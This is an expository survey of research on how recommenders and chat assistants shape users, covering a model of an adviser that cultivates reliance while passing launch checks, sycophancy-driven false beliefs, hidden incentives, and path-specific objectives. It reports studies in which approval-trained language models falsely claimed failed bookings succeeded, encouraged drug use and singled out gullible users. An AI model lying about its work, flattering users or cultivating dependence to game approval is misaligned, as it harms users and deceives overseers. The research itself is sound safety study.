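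Either way, the same songs and the same tastes produced different records of behavior. A platform that announces a new ranking signal may therefore change that signal before the new ranking recommends anything. The effect can also hide people's tastes from a system trained on those records, because someone who likes cats but scrolls past a cat video looks like someone who dislikes them.

### Reliance as an investment by the adviser

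A person can keep the same tastes and beliefs and still hand over more of her decisions to an automated adviser. Researchers in the "boxing" tradition of AI safety proposed making a powerful system safe by letting it only answer questions, because people can always ignore an answer. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) asks what happens if people ignore the answers less and less often. Oberman describes a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions. They are usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he can't reconstruct the route alone.

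In the model, *x* is the state of the person's affairs, *m* is the adviser's message and ε is reliance. The first equation gives the next state:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) T₀( · | x(t) ) + ε(t) D( · | x(t), m(t) )

The sign ~ means "drawn from". *T₀* is the distribution of next states when people act as they would have without the message, and *D* is the distribution when they follow its advice. With a reliance of 0.2, they follow the advice one time in five.

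The second equation makes reliance change:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η(m(t)) (1 − ε(t))

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how much a message builds it up. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Because of the factor 1 − ε, each message adds less as reliance grows. If η is 0.01 for every message and δ is 0, reliance starting from zero reaches 0.5 after 69 messages. If δ is also 0.01, it never rises above 0.5.

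Each round the adviser chooses between two kinds of message. An "answer" is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A "cultivate" message builds reliance at rate η but is a little less useful, so it loses an amount *c* of the user's approval. The adviser's reward is that approval, which also includes a bonus of α times the current reliance, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. (Whether training on approval produces systems that make this choice is a matter for the next section.)

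A discount factor γ gives the weight of next round's reward relative to this round's, so a higher γ means a more patient adviser. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message costs *c* now and adds αη to the reward in the next round, with the addition shrinking afterwards as reliance fades. The message pays for itself if γ exceeds

γ* = c / ( αη + c(1 − δ) )

Oberman's worked example has α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, so the threshold is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 is above this threshold, so it gains from sending a cultivating message. The message reduces its immediate reward by 0.1 but adds 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …), or 0.19, to its discounted future reward. If reliance faded by 5% a round, the threshold would rise to 0.952 and the same adviser would always answer.

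If sessions end after a fixed number of rounds and reliance then returns to zero, a cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session can produce gains in only the 14 later rounds. These gains add up to 0.097, less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message. Later messages have fewer rounds in which to produce gains, so if the first isn't worth sending, none of them are. In a 16-round session, the gains from the first message add up to 0.102, so the adviser's best policy includes cultivation.

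If the relationship has no end, the adviser cultivates at the start and stops when the remaining gain no longer covers the cost. With the same costs and no fading, the formulas give:

| Discount factor | Cultivating messages at the start | Reliance from then on | Longest session in which cultivating never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% | Any length |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% | 15 rounds |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% | 11 rounds |
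| 0.999 | 459 | 99% | 11 rounds |

How much the adviser values later rounds matters a great deal in an endless relationship but hardly at all in a short session. In a session of 11 rounds, even an adviser that valued all rounds equally would gain nothing by cultivating, because gaining 0.01 in each of the ten later rounds would only offset the initial loss of 0.1.

### Launch checks, caps and resets

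Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says. In his example, she chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Without the adviser, she always does the hard one. The adviser recommends the easy one in both its answering and its cultivating messages, so with reliance ε she can guarantee only 1 − ε per round.

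Suppose an inspector checks at launch that users ignore the adviser almost completely, and also requires that no message shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, ε. Every message meets the second requirement, because behaviour is a mixture in which the advice has weight ε. But the messages also raise ε. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 passes every check while reliance climbs from zero to 47%, and a more patient one passes while it climbs to 99%. Oberman proves that the inspector can't use reliance at launch to guarantee any limit below total loss without also accounting for how far ahead the adviser plans. He doesn't claim that the loss is large in every deployment.

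A lasting cap keeps reliance below some level throughout the relationship, by means that the conversation can't alter. With a cap of 5%, the person in the example can always guarantee 0.95 per round. The general theorem gives a much looser limit on the loss, the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.95 and a cap of 5%, that limit equals everything the person could have had. The adviser also still has a motive to cultivate reliance, because it gains by raising reliance up to the cap.

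A periodic reset can remove the adviser's motive to cultivate reliance. In the example, cultivation is never worthwhile for the adviser if the reset comes after 15 rounds or fewer. But if the adviser cultivates reliance for some other reason, the reset doesn't limit how far reliance grows within a session. By the fifteenth round, reliance would reach 13% at a rate of 0.01 per message and 96% at a rate of 0.2. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but an operator can wipe only the assistant's memory. A driver who has stopped checking directions may still not check them when the assistant has no record of him. The model can represent this as a high level of reliance after the reset, in which case the person starts each session with much of the control already gone.

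Neither measure reverses what people have already done on advice. Suppose someone has a good job that she can't get back once she leaves, and the adviser keeps telling her to leave. With reliance fixed at a cap of 5%, she has a 49% chance of still having the job after 14 rounds and less than a 1% chance after 100. Neither measure restores lost skills either, so a driver who has forgotten the roads would still have to relearn them after a reset.

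The model omits people who reason from advice instead of following it. A driver who sees an unexpected turn on the screen may infer that there is a jam ahead and choose a third road, so the message changes what he does even though he doesn't follow it. Oberman notes the omission and leaves open whether a person who uses messages this way always loses power as reliance rises. The model also represents trust in every kind of advice as a single number and assumes that what the person wants doesn't change.

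Two other assumptions seem more doubtful. One is that users' ratings include a bonus for reliance, without which the adviser has no incentive to cultivate reliance. The other is that helpful answers build no reliance, although the driver in Oberman's own example came to depend on the directions because they were usually right. If good answers build reliance too, it can grow without that incentive, and shortening sessions to remove the incentive would do less than the theorem suggests.

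The measure also counts a person's loss of control even if she is no worse off. An adviser that always recommended what she would have done anyway would leave her life unchanged, but her guarantee would still fall as she relied on it more. Oberman's full index credits such an adviser for the good outcome but also records that she could not resist if its recommendations changed.

### Flattery and false belief

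*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on how people's beliefs change, with 1,401 participants. In one task, people saw 12 faces at once and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. The first participants answered "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" about 65% of the time, amplifying their slight bias. New participants who saw the network's judgements went from about 50% "sad" answers to about 56%. Bias grew more in exchanges with the network than in exchanges between people, and participants often underestimated the network's influence. In another task, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgements.

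Here, influence passed from people to a machine and then to other people. The last group's answers did not train another network, so we don't know whether a second round would have added as much as the first. Judging the mood of a set of faces is also a quick task, and people have little reason to resist a second opinion on it.

Chat assistants can respond to one person's beliefs for hours, and some users have become sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. A common explanation is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. The paper uses a model to test whether sycophancy could produce such beliefs in someone who reasons correctly from what she hears.

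The user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. When it replies impartially, it picks one at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. She assumes every reply is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

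Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false view by 1.5. If she happens to voice that view first and the chatbot agrees, her belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to voice it again, and the chatbot, which has no aim of its own about vaccines, agrees again. Once replies for the false view outnumber those against it by twelve, her confidence passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

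The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Spirals into false belief were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when even a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. When all the replies were sycophantic, half the simulated users ended up certain of the falsehood. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented evidence to agree with the user, so fitting replies to the user's opinion had an effect beyond that of the false evidence alone.

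Making the chatbot truthful reduced the spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. An impartial chatbot reports evidence for the false view 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that view, which happens 64% of the time. A user who keeps voicing the false view therefore hears more true evidence for it than against it.

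Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic also helped. Warned users estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, and spirals became far less frequent. They were still more frequent than with an impartial chatbot when between a tenth and half of replies were sycophantic, but at higher rates users noticed the sycophancy. Warned users did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things than with one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

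Probability theory limits how often a user warned about a chatbot's sycophancy can be misled. If she correctly understands how the chatbot works and starts at even odds, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. A correct warning, fully understood, therefore makes such false confidence rare instead of common, though among hundreds of millions of users it would still affect a great many people.

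Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a chatbot's flattery. This is doubtful, because the unwarned user in their model reasons well from a wrong belief about the chatbot, and someone who stubbornly ignored the chatbot would do better. The modelled user also has no other source of information, whereas real people have friends and newspapers and can stop chatting. However, the researchers note that two men in well-known cases came to suspect flattery and carried on regardless. The model shows that agreement alone can cause a spiral, but not how often it does so among real users.

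### What conversations reveal

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An automated tool rated each conversation without showing the researchers the raw text. It mainly rated the potential for each of these three problems, because a transcript rarely shows them directly.

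Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or about health. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, users asked 50 or 100 times what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies word for word. A few later wrote that they regretted sending a reply because it "wasn't me".

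Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than the average conversation. Oberman assumes that the same person would rate the same answer higher after becoming more reliant. The finding fits this assumption but doesn't test it, because the ratings come from different conversations. People who ask for a complete script may be easier to please in the first place.

In conversations where users submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The assistant may have changed, people may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started to send feedback. Single transcripts can't distinguish between these explanations, because each covers only one conversation. Someone who has begun to rely on an assistant can produce the same transcript as someone who has always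 wanted to be told what to do.

Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered as long as she sees her situation accurately and acts on her values. But by Oberman's measure, following GPS lowers what she can guarantee, even if the directions are excellent. We can therefore infer little about how common reliance is from a rate of one in a thousand under the narrower definition.

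### Political opinions in real feeds

Field experiments on political opinion have less alarming results, though the results vary. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Naijia Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and varied how politically one-sided the recommendations were. This affected what people chose to watch, but the researchers found no consistent effect on attitudes to policy. They note that the exposure was short and that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

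In a longer experiment on the social network X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or hostility towards the other party.

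The accounts people followed plausibly explain the asymmetry. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, so it kept showing some of what the algorithm had introduced. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off may therefore find no effect even if turning it on had one. This matters for interpreting the large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no significant effect on political attitudes.

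These results don't contradict the work on chat assistants. Someone who sees a few slanted videos about the minimum wage has years of other information on the subject, while the user in the sycophancy model has none. The studies also examine different parts of the loop:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | What happened on the return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | What people believed about the algorithm | Likes, skips and listening time | Songs stayed random, so nothing came back |
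| Glickman and Sharot | Judgements from a network trained on people | Other people's judgements | The new judgements trained no further network |
| YouTube experiments | Slant of recommendations | Videos chosen and policy attitudes | The recommender did not retrain on the choices |
| X experiment | Type of feed | Engagement, accounts followed and opinions | The live feed could respond, but the effect was not measured separately |
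| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | Signs of potential harm in transcripts | Ratings were observed, but not their effect on later models |

Few studies measure a whole loop because the methods that identify one link tend to remove the others. Cen and colleagues chose songs at random so that participants' behaviour could not change what they heard next. Otherwise, each person would have heard a different sequence, and the researchers could not have told a reaction to the instructions from a reaction to the music. Leaving the loop closed, as on X, shows the total effect but not how much of it came from the algorithm responding to users. To measure that part separately, researchers would need to vary the advice and the system's response independently, and keep asking the same people what they think. Platforms control the advice and the response, but they don't log beliefs.

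An experiment that holds the ranking fixed can measure only the direct effect of slanted content on opinion. The total effect also depends on the loop gain, so a small experimental result doesn't rule out a much larger effect on a live platform whose ranking responds strongly to clicks.

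## When a system learns to profit from its own influence

A recommender can change its users without gaining anything from the change. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, viewers' interests drifted even when the service picked items at random. But a recommender that learns may also change its users because doing so improves its score, and more training can then make it better at changing them.

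*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes directed from incidental influence by whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a service shows a lot of chair clips, and watching them makes people click more readily on every later clip. Now suppose the same service were trained in a world where the clips had no such after-effect. If it would show fewer chair clips there, the after-effect was part of the reason for showing them, and if it would show just as many, the after-effect was incidental.

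A finished model usually can't adapt in this way, because its parameters no longer change. Kenton and colleagues therefore apply the test to the model together with the process that trained it. An installed thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing the mix of its users, as when inflammatory stories drive away moderate readers, or by changing what the same users like. Like the steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, both changes can raise accuracy by making the audience easier to predict.

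Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that an observer could easily confuse:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones. This incentive may stay hidden from a recommender that learns only from its current errors. Even if a change in training reveals it, the recommender may still not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which recommendations make people leave. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there is no incentive. Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should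 pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two unit tests

The supervised test asks for predictions of two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and gives the learner no inputs. A hidden state *s*, which is 0 or 1, affects how much *y*₁ varies:

y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²)

y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

N(0, σ²) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². If the learner's prediction for *y*₂ is above 0.5, the next state is 0 and the next *y*₁ is exactly 0. Otherwise the next state is 1.

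The intended solution is to predict 0 for both numbers. If σ² is 1, this gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for *y*₂ adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes all the error on *y*₁ from the next step onwards. Its total error falls to about 1.25 per step because its own predictions have made the world easier to predict.

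Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and the current state depends on the previous prediction. Raising the prediction for *y*₂ now can only increase the current error, so training moves it towards 0.

The other test is a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
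|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it shows that the agent has learned to increase its later rewards through its effect on its own future.

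The standard gradient-based learners passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the measure of success was the same. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for *y*₂ has a smaller error by the end of the interval, so the outer loop copies it.

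The failure rate rose with shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to select, and with larger populations, which contained more lucky outliers. Learners could fail even when the interval was a single step, too short for the outer loop to measure any later benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation explains this, because an agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be higher.

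The researchers tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, without copying learners, caused failures only when the interval was longer than one step. They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Each recorded action had usually followed the same action, so cooperating and defecting could have similar estimated values. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An algorithm can therefore learn to cooperate even if it has no outer loop and is set to ignore future rewards.

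### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to hide the incentive again. The method runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so the benefit of one learner's actions goes to another learner.

If an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects each stay in their own copy of the game, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. If they trade places at every step, the cooperator always arrives after a defection and earns −1, while the defector always arrives after cooperation and earns 1/2. The outer loop then copies the defector, as intended.

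In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. At each step, a user of some type arrives, and the recommender chooses a type of article for the top position. Users of that type then become more interested in the topic shown, and more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked the article. Loyal types visit more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps.

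Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster and typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Since more accurate recommenders might change users more regardless of how they were trained, the researchers compared systems at the same accuracy. Population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only above 60% accuracy, and changed them less at low accuracy. Every recommendation changes tastes in this simulation by design, so the experiment can show that population-based training adds to the drift, but not that real news services cause any.

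Context swapping did not work in the recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran a version of the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and offered an explanation. Each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also become less alike over time. At first, moving between them slowed learning and reduced the drift. Later, the variety among copies made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed people the same topics more often, which increased the drift.

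### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive from the objective. To locate the incentive, they used causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark which variables are decisions and which are utilities, the quantities the system maximises. All other variables are chance nodes. Arrows into a decision show the information the system has when it decides.

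*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The decision is the recommendation, and the utility is the person's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count from a tracker, but the program receives only the step count.

In this diagram, the program would do better if someone raised physical activity, because an arrow leads from activity to fitness. Everitt and colleagues call this an intervention incentive. But the program cannot influence activity, because no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity. If eating more gave the person energy to exercise, the diagram would need that arrow, and the program could have an instrumental control incentive. This means it could gain by using activity as a means to fitness.

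For a system that makes a single decision, the test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility:

decision → variable → utility

If no such path exists, the system has no control incentive over the variable. If one exists, the system may have an incentive, depending on the numbers. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path passes through that outcome.

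For the chair videos, the path runs from today's recommendation to tomorrow's tastes and then to tomorrow's clicks. Whether this path belongs in the diagram depends on the training method as well as the viewer. If training counts only today's clicks, the path does not end at a utility. An outer loop that selects recommenders by tomorrow's clicks makes those clicks a utility. A diagram drawn from the stated objective alone could therefore miss the incentive that appeared in the unit tests.

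### Training as if the effect on the person did not count

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its recommender should reward, but leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't protect them if they affect clicks.

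A path-specific objective deals with this by cutting the path through the delicate part. It scores an action *a* by the reward that would follow if the delicate part, *Z*, developed as it would have under some default action *ā*:

score(a) = E[ reward after a, with Z as it would have been after ā ]

Suppose a viewer has a 60% chance of clicking on a gardening clip and a 50% chance of clicking on a chair clip. Showing her a chair clip today raises her chance of clicking on another one tomorrow to 80%. Over two days, chair clips bring an average of 1.3 clicks and gardening clips 1.2, so a recommender that looks two days ahead shows chairs. Under the path-specific objective, with a default that leaves her tastes unchanged, showing a chair clip today can score at most 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1, so the recommender shows gardening. But if she inherits a broken chair and her interest rises to 80% for that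 reason, the recommender switches to chairs.

Farquhar and colleagues show the same behaviour in a small game where a person blocks the short path to an ice-cream cone. An agent can take the long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into the river and take the short path for a reward of 10. A standard agent pushes the person. An agent trained on a score that holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, because that score gives it no reason to push anyone. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

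The designer needs a good deal of causal knowledge to calculate this score. They must choose the variables, draw the arrows, decide which parts are delicate, and observe those parts at least partly, which is hard for beliefs. They also have to estimate what would have happened under the default, for which Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

- simulate the person under a default policy that the designer trusts
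- use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes
- keep the delicate state as it was at the start

Experiments alone aren't enough to calculate the score when effects last more than one step. A platform can show some people chair clips and others gardening clips, but nobody can both watch the chair clip and have the tastes she would have had without it. The calculation also requires assumptions, such as those a designer can build into a simulation. Even a poor estimate removes the control incentive if the estimate doesn't depend on the action, though it may lead to bad recommendations.

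In the rerun of the news simulation, all three methods slowed the drift in tastes, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed as fast as before. The researchers intended this, because they thought it fair for a service to win loyalty by being good. Tastes still drifted because people in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations change their tastes.

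Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. In their example of an unstable case, the most interesting content for someone with a certain world-view also happens to radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise would still show that content. Designers can show that a system is unstable by finding one harmful example, but proving stability is much harder.

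### Recommenders that count the change as a cost

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to reduce the preference shift itself, including any accidental shift. They simulated users who gradually adopt tastes they expect the service to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

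The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. They judged users' choices by the users' tastes at each moment, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a penalised recommender, giving all three judgements equal weight.

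| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about a third, but users ended up choosing things that had almost no value by their original tastes. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender lost some engagement but did far better on the other two measures. The unpenalised myopic recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less.

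A platform can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer them from what 7,500 simulated users had seen and chosen. A penalised recommender trained on this model did almost as well with the simulated users as one trained on them directly. The model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's value by original tastes, at 1.28 instead of −0.08, but still ranked it below the penalised one.

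Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings need not have this property. Their method also assumes a known rule for how tastes lead to choices. Their results show what a penalty can do where the incentive is strong, but they don't measure how strong the incentive is on any platform.

### Language models trained on approval

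For a chat assistant, the score may be the user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The developer of this small model had already trained it to behave safely. After each round of ratings, the researchers updated the model and collected new conversations. About 128,000 starting prompts covered four kinds of use: talking through personal problems, booking travel, getting advice about risky actions, and asking political questions.

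Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. Users couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or to leave out the bad consequences of something the user was considering.

These results assumed that every user would reward such replies. For the personal conversations, the researchers then gave some users a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had only those users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

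Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety data made little difference, even at 75% of the training mix. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying about bookings. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The assistant still had an incentive to avoid bad ratings, and the filter had blocked only the most obvious way to do so.

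Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. The control test doesn't depend on that text, because it is based on what the training rewards.

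These experiments support only part of the story of Oberman's adviser, which gives up some approval now to build reliance that benefits it later. The models profited from influence within one or two exchanges, which requires no plan to make a person dependent over months. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not observe a model giving up approval to build reliance.

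All the users were simulated, and the models are old. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. Training on paid evaluators' ratings should give a model less scope for targeting than training on feedback from its own users, because it usually has no information about the evaluators but may have a great deal about its users.

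In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report that misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences, a setting that again rewards models for winning approval. They also point to growing interest in training models on simulated users, which would make the realism of those users very important. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests that milder forms of such misalignment can reach real products.

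*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models on real people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. The study measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much those tactics change what people believe and do (efficacy). Using real people fills a gap left by simulated users, but a test of finished models can't show where a tendency to manipulate came from. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on approval.

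### When the influence is wanted

Removing every incentive to influence people would also remove some of the most useful ones. Tutors and therapy chatbots exist mainly to change the people who use them. Krueger and colleagues point out that a collision-warning system causes auto-induced distributional shift whenever it works, because the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen. They also wouldn't want a system to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

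In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) accept this point but argue that it leaves designers with a difficult choice. If a system can change how a person judges its actions, the designer must decide which judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as *R*_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can affect both the world and θ.

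In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Before he believes in them, he rates an exposure at −100. Afterwards, he rates each further exposure at 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each exposure breaks even after two and gains from the third. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimised for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

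The paper compares eight possible objectives. Five of them show the difficulty:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes Bob a conspiracy theorist because he will approve later |
| The person at the end | The system gains by changing Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| The person at the start | The system keeps Derek in a life he has come to hate |
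| The person as he would have been without the system | The system still pushes Derek into poetry, and has no reason to help anyone improve on what would have happened anyway |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | The system shows clickbait, which wins a click but loses trust |

Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives in the fourth row. They also show that no planning horizon is generally safe, because a shorter one removes the incentive to convert Bob, but removing the incentive to show clickbait takes a longer one.

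As an alternative, they propose allowing influence if it is "unambiguously desirable". The result must be at least as good as if the system had done nothing, judged by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. A collision warning would normally pass, since the driver prefers not to crash both before and after hearing it. Converting Bob fails the test because his original self objects. But the rule can be so strict that only doing nothing satisfies it.

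Good arguments are a harder case. Suppose someone rejects a view and would rather not hear arguments for it, but then hears a sound one and is glad she did. Her ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. In such cases a designer can't tell from the ratings alone whether the person has learned something or been manipulated, so someone has to judge the argument itself.

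## Making the influencer impossible to influence

Path-specific objectives and penalties change what a system gains from its effect on people, but people's behaviour still affects the system. A more drastic option is to stop people from influencing the system at all, so that influence runs only one way. Jaques and colleagues did something like this in their first experiment because they wanted to reward software agents for influencing one another, and that reward is hard to define when two agents influence each other at the same moment.

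### Acting first

An agent's reward at each step of the game is

r = αe + βc

where *e* is what the agent earns in the game, *c* measures its influence on other agents, and α and β are weights the researchers choose. For an influencer *k*, the influence term adds up one number for each other agent *j*:

c = Σ D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

The first set of probabilities describes what *j* will do, given *k*'s actual move *a*ₖ and *j*'s own view of the game, *s*ⱼ. The second describes what *j* would do on average over all the moves *k* might have made. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hashemi and colleagues used to compare shares of song recommendations. *D* is zero if *j* ignores *k*.

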